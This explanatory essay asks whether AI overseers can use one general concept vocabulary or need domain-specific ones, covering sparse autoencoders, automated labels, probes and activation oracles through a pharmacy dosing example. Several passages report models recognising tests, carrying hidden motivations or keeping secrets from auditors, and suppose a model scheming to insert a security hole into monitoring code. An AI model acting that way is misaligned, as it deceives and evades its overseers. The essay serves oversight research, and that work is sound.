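# Whether AI oversight can rely on one general concept vocabulary or needs domain-specific ones

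## What a concept vocabulary is and which kinds an overseer can choose

An AI model such as a large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers, and turns the final ones into an output. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in between represent. A concept vocabulary is the set of named concepts an overseer uses to describe what a model represents. It consists of directions inside the model and the labels that people or other AI models attach to them.

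Every concept vocabulary comes from a body of data, often a broad mixture of text. A hospital, a software company and a robotics firm may all build on the same model, but they worry about different concepts. Overseers therefore have to choose between one general vocabulary and separate ones for fields such as medicine, code and robotics.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an AI assistant, a language model that reads doctors' notes, writes short programs to calculate doses, and sends instructions to a robot dispenser. A second model, in the dispenser, turns camera images and the assistant's instructions into arm movements. A note gives a child's weight as 40, meaning pounds, but the assistant's program treats it as kilograms. At 15 milligrams of the drug per kilogram, the child should get about 270 milligrams, but the dispenser counts out 600.

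An overseer can't tell from the note and the program whether the assistant's model represented the unit when it read the note and then lost it, or never represented it at all. The overseer might be able to tell from the numbers inside the model, if somebody has a name for the relevant concept.

### From activations to named features

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. For each word or piece of a word, each layer of a language model produces a list of these numbers, called a vector, usually with thousands of entries. Most researchers expect to learn little from a single entry, so they look for directions in the space of all possible activations. They call a direction a feature when some method has identified it as a candidate concept.

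The usual method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list. That list is its dictionary. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write the idea as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where x is the activation, x₀ a constant starting point, each d a feature direction of length one, and each f a strength that is zero or positive. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input.

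Shrink this to a made-up activation of four numbers, (3.1, 5.4, 2.6, 1.0), which the assistant's model computes when it reaches the "40" in the note. Set x₀ to zero and let three features be active:

| Label | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| body weight | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| patient is a child | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 1.5, 2, 0) |
| weight is in pounds | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
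| Sum | | | (3, 5.5, 2.6, 0.8) |

The sum comes close to the real activation, and the difference is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. Real dictionaries are far bigger. O'Neill and colleagues trained some with about 16,000 features and others with about a million, aiming for between 20 and roughly 650 active at a time.

If the pounds feature is deleted from the dictionary and the other two are left as they are, the sum still accounts for about 97% of the activation's squared length. Researchers often grade dictionaries on a similar measure, variance explained, which is the share of the variation in activations that a dictionary reproduces. A dictionary could score very well on it and still be unable to express the one fact that more than doubled the dose. An overseer would rather know the vocabulary's coverage, meaning what share of the concepts a model uses in a field can be expressed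 in the vocabulary, but coverage is much harder to measure.

The labels don't come from the arithmetic. A person or, more often now, another language model reads passages where a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, which can be bad even if the direction is real. The label score measures how well a reader who knows only that description can predict when the feature is active.

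To build a probe, the overseer starts with a concept, such as pounds, collects notes with weights in pounds and notes with weights in kilograms, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the model's activations alone. This requires no dictionary, but someone must think of the concept first. The classifier will also use any other difference between the two sets of notes, such as which clinic wrote them.

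### What overseers do with a vocabulary

The most routine job is monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Effective monitoring should catch mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies. The easiest evidence to read is the text a model produces, including its written reasoning, but this evidence may be becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is why there is interest in monitors that read activations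 directly.

A monitor has to run all the time, so it has to use little compute. Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours probes as a first layer of defence because they mostly reuse numbers the model has already computed. In the pharmacy, a probe for pounds could check every note and hold the order for a human pharmacist if the probe fires but the program contains no conversion.

Audits before release are more open-ended, because the auditor, a person or an AI agent, looks for faults or hidden behaviour without knowing which ones are there. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The company used it in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The descriptions showed signs that the model represented the task as a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding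 test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. An auditor with only a list of programming concepts would probably have had no entry for "this is a test".

An overseer may also want to trace the cause of a failure. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the same tool helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. Google DeepMind's team gives a more serious hypothetical, in which a model inserts a security hole into critical monitoring code. The code alone may look identical whether the model was scheming or confused, but the developer should sound the alarm in the first case and needs only a much more ordinary fix in the second.

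The three jobs place different demands on a vocabulary. A monitor needs a few concepts that it can read reliably on every input. An audit needs breadth, since a clean result means little if the vocabulary had no concept for the fault. An investigation needs only one good lead that other methods can then confirm. Google DeepMind's team considers interpretability good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so it prefers gathering evidence about a single incident to proving that a model is aligned. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey, it long aimed to decompose models fully, but over the past year it has turned towards monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. An incomplete vocabulary is still useful for this kind of work, provided the overseer has some idea of what is missing.

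### Same features, same labels or same readers

"One vocabulary" can mean that overseers use the same features, the same labels or the same readers, and people arguing about generality often conflate these meanings.

Sharing features, the strictest version, means using the same directions in the same model. The pharmacy assistant and the dispenser cannot share features in this literal sense, because their activations lie in different spaces and a direction from one has no meaning in the other without some translation. Sharing can also fail within a single model. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on the same model and data from different random starting points and got substantially different features. Two hospitals that follow the same recipe on the same model would therefore not automatically get the same dictionary.

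Two systems can share a label even if the features behind it track different things. For example, the assistant and the dispenser could each have a feature labelled "wrong medicine", and the hospital could count both under one heading in its incident log. One direction can also acquire two labels. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which a neuron, one of the model's own units, appears to respond to one kind of input when researchers search one dataset and to another kind when they search a different one. A labeller working from web pages and a labeller working from clinical notes could therefore label the same neuron differently and both be right about what they saw.

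Whoever reads the labels also has to understand them. A pharmacist can act on "dose reduced for kidney disease" but may not know what "integer overflow" means. Experts can also struggle with new concepts in their own field. Anwar and colleagues discuss a study by Schut and others of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The study extracted chess concepts that do not appear in human games. Expert players could comprehend these concepts but struggled to learn the ones that conflicted heavily with their existing beliefs about good play.

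The hospital can mix these. It could train three dictionaries, label them all in plain English, and have one AI agent read everything. Or it could keep one dictionary with two sets of labels, one for pharmacists and one for engineers. Shared features reduce training and upkeep, shared labels make findings comparable, and a shared reader sees the whole chain. The shared reader may help most with the misread weight, because the program is correct for kilograms and the dispenser delivered exactly what the instruction specified.

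### The options

The default is a general dictionary, trained on broad data and used in every domain. Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, is the standard example. The pharmacy would download a dictionary, if one exists for its model, and hope it contains a concept like "weight is in pounds".

If the general dictionary lacks a feature the overseer needs, the overseer can keep that dictionary and add to it. The toy example shows why this might work. With the pounds feature deleted, the part of the activation left over is (0.1, −0.1, 0.6, 1.0), which points almost exactly in the missing direction. A second, smaller dictionary trained on such leftovers from pharmacy text could recover the feature without changing the existing ones. Real leftovers are messier but still have structure. O'Neill and colleagues cite findings that a simple linear formula can predict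 a large part of SAE error from the activation, which suggests that many features are missing from the dictionary.

A more drastic step is to train the whole dictionary on one field. O'Neill and colleagues trained one on about 195,000 medical question-and-answer examples and obtained features for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis.

All of these methods derive their concepts from data. Experts can instead choose the concepts themselves. For example, pharmacists write down the twenty or fifty things that must never go wrong, and engineers either train a probe for each or build a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the listed concepts and then derives its answer from those alone. A short list is easy to check and to explain to a regulator. But Anwar and colleagues argue that a search for known concepts may miss whatever the model uses that people have no concept for,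 and they think this is most worrying in fields where AI outperforms humans.

Finally, an overseer can do without a fixed list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The description can mention anything that language can express, including pounds, but it can also be false. Anthropic warns that descriptions sometimes include details that were not in the text, and that the tool generates hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it reads, which rules out running it on every token of a long transcript.

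In a dissenting essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons in modern models are understandable without a learned dictionary. If this holds up, an overseer's options would change, because the model itself would supply the features and every overseer of that model would share them. Someone would still have to choose the labels and find readers for them.

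### The case for one vocabulary, and for several

The main practical advantage of a general vocabulary is that it takes less upkeep. A dictionary belongs to one model, and usually to one layer of it, so a new model needs a new dictionary, or three if each of three fields has its own. Findings from separate dictionaries are also hard to compare. If the medical dictionary reveals a problem and the coding dictionary doesn't, the model may behave differently in the two fields, or the coding dictionary may lack the relevant feature.

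A better argument for a general dictionary, at least for safety, is that nobody has to foresee the field or the fault. The concepts behind serious misbehaviour, such as concealment or the suspicion of being tested, are not specific to pharmacy, so a dictionary trained on pharmacy notes probably has few features for them. There is some evidence that generic tools can find faults nobody planned for. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, like putting chocolate in every recipe, and asked auditors to find it without access to the training data. Auditors who had the sentence-writing tool succeeded 12–15% of the time, and those without it less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Both the sentence-writing tool and the SAEs in this test were trained only on generic data, so the result supports free description trained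 on broad data but gives little support to the general dictionary.

The case for specialisation starts from the fixed size of an SAE's dictionary. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing activations overall, so the available features go to frequent patterns and rare ones are left out. Enlarging the dictionary fixes this only slowly. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's earlier work, in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary may also lack a feature for the difference between a slow-release tablet and an ordinary one, which is essential to a pharmacist even though a general reader would hardly notice it.

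O'Neill and colleagues found that their medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope dictionaries on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. This is a sizeable gain, but it does not establish that the extra variance contains the concepts a pharmacist needs, for the same reason that the 97% figure in the toy example was not reassuring.

The dispenser raises a different difficulty because its outputs are movements. A dictionary built from text may have no entries for the things that matter about them, such as how hard the gripper closes or how far the arm is from the right drawer. A bigger general text corpus won't help, so someone would have to collect recordings of the robot at work.

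## Building a general dictionary and labelling it automatically

A single training run produces an SAE's dictionary, and a separate procedure then labels the entries. The choice of text affects both which concepts get an entry and which label an overseer reads for each one.

### Training the dictionary

The first step is to run the model over a large corpus and save its activations at one layer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens of web text and layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, because the team expected to find abstract concepts there.

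The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns each activation x into a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, and bᵢ is a single number. The encoder multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight, sums the products, adds bᵢ, and replaces a negative result with zero. If bᵢ is well below zero, the feature stays off unless the sum of the products is large enough to offset it.

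The second half, the decoder, adds up the features in proportion to their strengths, as in the pharmacy example, to give a reconstruction x̂.

Training adjusts the weights, the offsets and the directions together to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the saved activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes the SAE's total activation strength, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this term the SAE could reproduce its training data without separating it into meaningful parts. If λ is too large, the SAE loses information.

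In the toy activation from the pharmacy, for example, "body weight" can be held at a strength of 5 and "patient is a child" at 2.5. The strength of "weight is in pounds" that gives the lowest loss is then 1.16 when λ is zero and 0.66 when λ is 1. It is zero once λ reaches 2.32, so the SAE's description of the note no longer includes pounds. By the same calculation, "body weight" stays above zero until λ reaches almost 10.

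The drop from 1.16 to 0.66 is an unwanted side effect, because the feature is still on but its strength is now wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes several designs that address this and related problems. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. With k at 2, the toy example would again lose the pounds. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one.

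Researchers therefore have two main settings to choose. The width of the dictionary, M in the formula, limits how many concepts can have an entry. The number of active features limits how many entries can describe one token. More active features usually improve the reconstruction but give the overseer longer descriptions to read. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a fairly small experiment, uses dictionaries of 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers, with 64, 128 or 256 features active at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance.

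A dictionary's advertised width can overstate how many features it can use, because some never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Many TopK SAEs now add a loss term that brings dead features back into use.

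For a small model, none of this takes much compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to train an SAE with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens. A hospital using a model of that size could reasonably train separate dictionaries for notes and code. Compute becomes a serious reason to share one dictionary when the model is large or the dictionary needs to be large.

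### Why frequent concepts get the entries

The loss is an average over tokens, so a feature lowers it by the error removed at each use multiplied by how often the feature is used. Suppose body weights in pounds appear once in ten million tokens. The pounds feature in the toy example cuts the squared error from 1.38 to 0.06 each time, an average reduction of about 0.00000013 per token. A punctuation feature might remove only 0.01 each time, but on every hundredth token, for an average reduction of 0.0001, roughly 750 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, the punctuation feature gets the place, because the loss doesn't include the harm a wrong dose can do.

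Templeton and colleagues measured this effect in 2024. To find out whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. The model then wrote a label for each feature, and a person checked whether any label referred specifically to the concept. The figure of about 60% for London's boroughs comes from this test.

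They then took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared whether each dictionary had a feature for a concept with how often the concept's name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if its name occurred slightly less than once every N tokens, where N is the dictionary's number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is very roughly once every 12 million tokens. Extending the pattern, they estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

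That estimate is more than two years old and comes from one model and four kinds of simple noun, so it is only a rough guide to how much compute a larger general dictionary would need. Templeton and colleagues expected the training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the compute to grow with the product of data and features. On those assumptions, going from 12 million to a billion working features would take about 7,000 times the compute.

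A combination of entries may still express a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together are enough to identify New York City. This helps someone reading a full description of one activation, but it is less useful for a monitor, because somebody has to know in advance which combination to watch for.

The SAE's training text closely resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained the model, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE's chance of learning a feature for a concept depended on the concept's frequency in the SAE's text or in the model's. The answer matters a lot for the choice between general and domain dictionaries. If it depends on the SAE's text, a hospital can make a clinical concept a thousand times more common by training the SAE on clinical notes. If the concept was so rare in the model's training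 text that the model barely represents it, a different corpus for the SAE won't help. O'Neill and colleagues got better reconstruction from medical text, which suggests that the SAE's corpus matters at least somewhat.

Korznikov and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them into each activation, so they knew every true feature and its frequency. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

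Frequency was only part of the problem. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so these percentages don't transfer directly to a language model. But they show that a dictionary can reconstruct its input reasonably well without finding the right features.

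### Writing the labels and scoring them

A pharmacist can't use a dictionary of 73,728 features until someone labels them, and there are too many for people to label by reading examples. Researchers usually use two language models instead. They first run the original model and its SAE over a corpus and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they show the first language model a sample of the texts that activate it, and that model writes a label. The second model receives only the label and some unseen texts, and predicts which of those texts activate the feature.

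*Group-SAE* (2024), for example, gives the first model twenty 32-token passages for each feature, ten that activate the feature and ten chosen at random. Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 of the strongest examples to write each label. They tested each label on 50 texts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not, and scored it by the share of correct predictions.

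The prediction task has several versions. In detection, the second model judges whole passages. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, it predicts the actual strength at each token, which gives more information but takes much more compute. The result in all three depends on the scoring model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that larger models get higher scores on average from the same labels, so two label scores are comparable only if the same model produced them.

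Sampling examples at several activation strengths matters because the strongest ones can be unrepresentative. The best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its highest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. An online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that such names give a false sense of security. A monitor that reported a reference to the bridge whenever this feature was active would therefore usually be wrong.

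Labels can also be too broad, and this is harder to catch. Take a feature that really tracks body weights in pounds, and compare the label "a person's weight" with the label "a person's weight in pounds". Precision is the share of the texts picked out by the label on which the feature is in fact active. Recall is the share of the active texts that the label picks out. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

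In the usual test of 50 active texts and 50 random web texts, the broad label picks out 48 of the active texts and one of the random ones, because web pages seldom state anyone's weight. The exact label picks out 47 of the active texts and none of the random ones. If both labels are applied to 10,000 pharmacy notes, in which the feature is active on 200 and another 5,000 give a weight in kilograms, the broad label picks out 192 of the 200 and all 5,000 others. The exact label picks out 188 of the 200 and 10 other notes by mistake.

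| Label and test texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person's weight", web texts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| "a person's weight in pounds", web texts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| "a person's weight", pharmacy notes | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| "a person's weight in pounds", pharmacy notes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The two labels perform equally well on web texts, but the broad one is useless on pharmacy notes, even though the feature and the label are the same. The random web texts were too easy a test because hardly any of them contained the near misses needed to expose the problem.

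In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring measures for this kind of weakness. They took the correct concept for a neuron or other unit and either removed half of its positive cases, making it too narrow, or added false ones, making it too broad. A sound measure should give both altered versions a lower score. F1, correlation and three other measures passed. Recall on its own failed, because a label like "animal" gets a perfect score on a neuron that responds only to pets. Scoring on a mixture of top examples and random ones also failed. This fits the pharmacy case, since F1 is a reasonable measure but the choice of texts can make its scores misleading. For a specialist field, at least some of the inactive texts should therefore come from that field.

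Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active. As Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, it does not describe what would change in the model if the feature were switched off. They infer part of this effect from the model's weights by checking which output words the feature's direction promotes. By their criterion, about a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 models were clearly linked to a coherent group of words. Switching these features off changed the score of the expected word far more than switching off comparable features without such a link. The other features may well have important effects, such as directing the model's attention to another part of the text, but a label based on example passages is unlikely to mention them.

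### One concept in several features

A concept often matches several features, rather than the one or none that the pounds example assumed. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the million-feature dictionary had a single "San Francisco" feature. The 4-million one had two in its place, and the 34-million one had eleven. Researchers call this splitting. The larger dictionaries also had new features, such as ones for earthquakes, with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, so an overseer who uses a larger dictionary gets both more concepts and more fragments of old ones.

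A monitor can cope with splitting if it watches all the fragments. Absorption is harder to deal with, because a general feature develops gaps where a more specific one takes over, and its label doesn't show these gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) includes an early example, a feature that was active only on apostrophes but missed those in words like "we'll" and "don't", which activated other features instead.

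The sparsity term explains why training produces such gaps. Every weight in pounds is also a body weight, so the toy dictionary uses two features on the "40", at strengths of 5 and 1. If training merges them into one feature, "body weight in pounds", that points along the sum of their directions, the reconstruction is exactly the same, but the total strength drops from 6 to about 5.1, so the loss falls. The general "body weight" feature can then be inactive on this note and still work on every note in kilograms. A pharmacist who trusts the label and builds a check on "body weight" would miss exactly the notes that cause the dosing error.

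The usual label score does little to catch this problem, since random web texts rarely include the cases where the general feature fails to activate. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for these gaps in SAEs for images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* A "tennis" feature should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, so they measured how often a specific feature activates without its general parent. They also found a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the specific feature strengthens. Both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies they studied.

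Some concepts may not suit single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined quantities that vary continuously, such as age and temperature, in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The activations lay along smooth curves, and SAEs covered each curve with several features, some sensitive to a narrow range and others overlapping. A dictionary might likewise represent a child's weight through a dozen features that each cover part of the range, none of which would be labelled "body weight" on its own. Bhalla and colleagues propose searching for groups of features that belong together. They acknowledge that this is unreliable when a feature contributes to more than one concept, but consider it the best option for now.

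### Testing dictionaries against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether a partly random dictionary would do worse on the standard tests. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three versions in which one component stayed at or near its random starting values. The first version fixed the feature directions and trained only the rest. The second fixed the encoder weights, so which texts activated each feature was largely random. The third let the feature directions move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

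The baselines performed about as well as fully trained SAEs. Their average label score reached 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs. The single feature that best detected a concept such as sentiment had an accuracy of 0.69 in the baselines and 0.72 in the trained SAEs. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

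Most of these near-ties come from the third version, however, and its restriction is mild. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to it. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The stricter versions did clearly worse on several tests. In one comparison they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85% for the trained SAE. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. But fixed directions detected single concepts as well as learned ones in at least one setting, at 0.70 each, since with tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will fit almost any concept by luck.

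Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE, replacing the trained weights of open Pythia models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. SAEs trained on these random models often got label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real ones. But features from the random models mostly responded to one word or a few in every layer, while features from the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. A high average label score can therefore come from a dictionary of features that only detect particular words. A feature that detects the letters "lb" is not enough for an overseer who wants to know whether the model registered the wrong unit.

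Trained SAEs do score higher on these tests than untrained ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection for a trained dictionary of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9b, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 for an untrained SAE. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of how patients' diseases develop over time, found an even larger gap in reconstruction. The SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 67% for random features. Random features still did better on some measures of association with patient characteristics, and the model's own units, with activations below a threshold set to zero, beat the SAE at recovering explicit rules. That last result gives some support to Cammarata's suspicion that individual neurons are often readable already.

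Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and most of the later work has gone into finding better tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite. The label score was at least repeatable, averaging 0.839 and barely varying over five runs on one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Two other measures were so poor that they sometimes gave lower scores to SAEs with more training. The test of detecting concepts from a few features tracked true quality fairly well on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin couldn't check label scores this way, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words. When the SAEs under comparison were similar, which one scored best on most measures was largely chance.

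In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched each attribute that people had marked in a set of images to a small group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each matching score, to remove the advantage of having many features. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a striped belly and the same bird with a plain one, and checked whether the matched features switched on and off accordingly. Of the measures they tried on the vision models CLIP and DINOv2, only these two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

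A pharmacy could do the same with pairs of notes that are identical except for the unit. If the dictionary has a usable entry for pounds, the same small group of features should respond across the pairs, whatever the patient's age or the clinic's style. A larger dictionary may not do better on this test. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes, and dictionaries of moderate size balanced the two best.

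## Describing activations in ordinary language instead of a fixed list

A dictionary can only express the concepts it has entries for, alone or in combination. Since about 2024, several groups have tried to replace the fixed list with a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. In the pharmacy, the overseer would give this model the activations from the "40" in the doctor's note and ask which unit the weight is in. If this worked well enough, the hospital could use one such model for notes, programs and instructions, and would mostly not have to choose between general and specialised vocabularies.

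### Training a model to answer questions about activations

The simplest methods need no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a language model and prompt the model to describe it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that these methods do not teach the model what such an input means. LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds that step by training the model on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the training data and tested the trained model, which it calls an activation oracle, on tasks unlike those in training.

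An oracle starts as a copy of the model under inspection. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this weight in pounds?" Early in the oracle's processing, each activation goes in at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here v is the activation from the inspected model, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖ ‖ means length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle receives only the direction of v. In the toy pharmacy activation, removing the contribution of "weight is in pounds" turns that direction by only about eight degrees, and the oracle would have to answer differently for two inputs that close together.

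Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on three kinds of task. In the first, the inspected model has instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the model's tone or constraints. The second turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples, including clinical notes and code.

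The full mixture had about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the open model Qwen3-8B, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and then used it without extra work on fine-tuned versions, which had been trained further on a smaller dataset. The hospital therefore might not have to repeat the training whenever it adjusts its assistant.

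### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Most tests required the oracle to find something that fine-tuning had put into a model but the input text did not reveal. In one, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

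The earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps, whereas the oracle needed a single question (the better of two wordings the researchers tried). But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did worse than the best method that uses only the model's output, which had the model complete a sentence like "The secret is". An accuracy of 21% also means that about four in five answers were wrong. An auditor who can check each guess may still find such answers useful, but a monitor can't delay prescriptions because of them.

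A correct answer can also mislead, through what researchers call text inversion. Suppose the note says that the patient is five years old and weighs 40. An oracle that recovers those words from the activations could work out by itself that a five-year-old is unlikely to weigh 40 kilograms and answer "pounds". The overseer would conclude that the assistant had represented the unit and then lost it, when only the oracle had made the inference.

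Li and colleagues designed a test to rule this out, and Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt it. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked, for example, what the person's favourite food was. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The prompt did not contain the answers, so some of the information must have come from something else in the activations, though it is unclear how much information they held. Li and colleagues' probes were right only 25% of the time on a related dataset.

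Training on all three kinds of task gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues held the total for Qwen3-8B at 400,000 examples and gave 60% of them to predicting nearby text. Most scores rose, even though the oracle saw fewer questions and answers. This is some reason to add clinical notes to a broad mixture instead of training a medical oracle on clinical notes alone, but the experiment varied the kinds of task more than the fields the text came from.

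Later work has tried to make these readers more reliable and usable across models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main faults. It proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, a stronger injection, and training on text written by the inspected model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared reader with a small adapter for each inspected model, and reports results competitive with models that explain themselves. This comes close to the single reader the hospital wants, at least for language models. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding that models explain their own computations better than a different model does, which is some evidence against sharing a reader.

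### Descriptions that nobody has to ask for

An oracle moves the vocabulary into the question, so somebody still has to think of pounds. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), Anthropic's tool that writes a description of each activation, removes that requirement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two halves to minimise the average of

‖v − R(z)‖²

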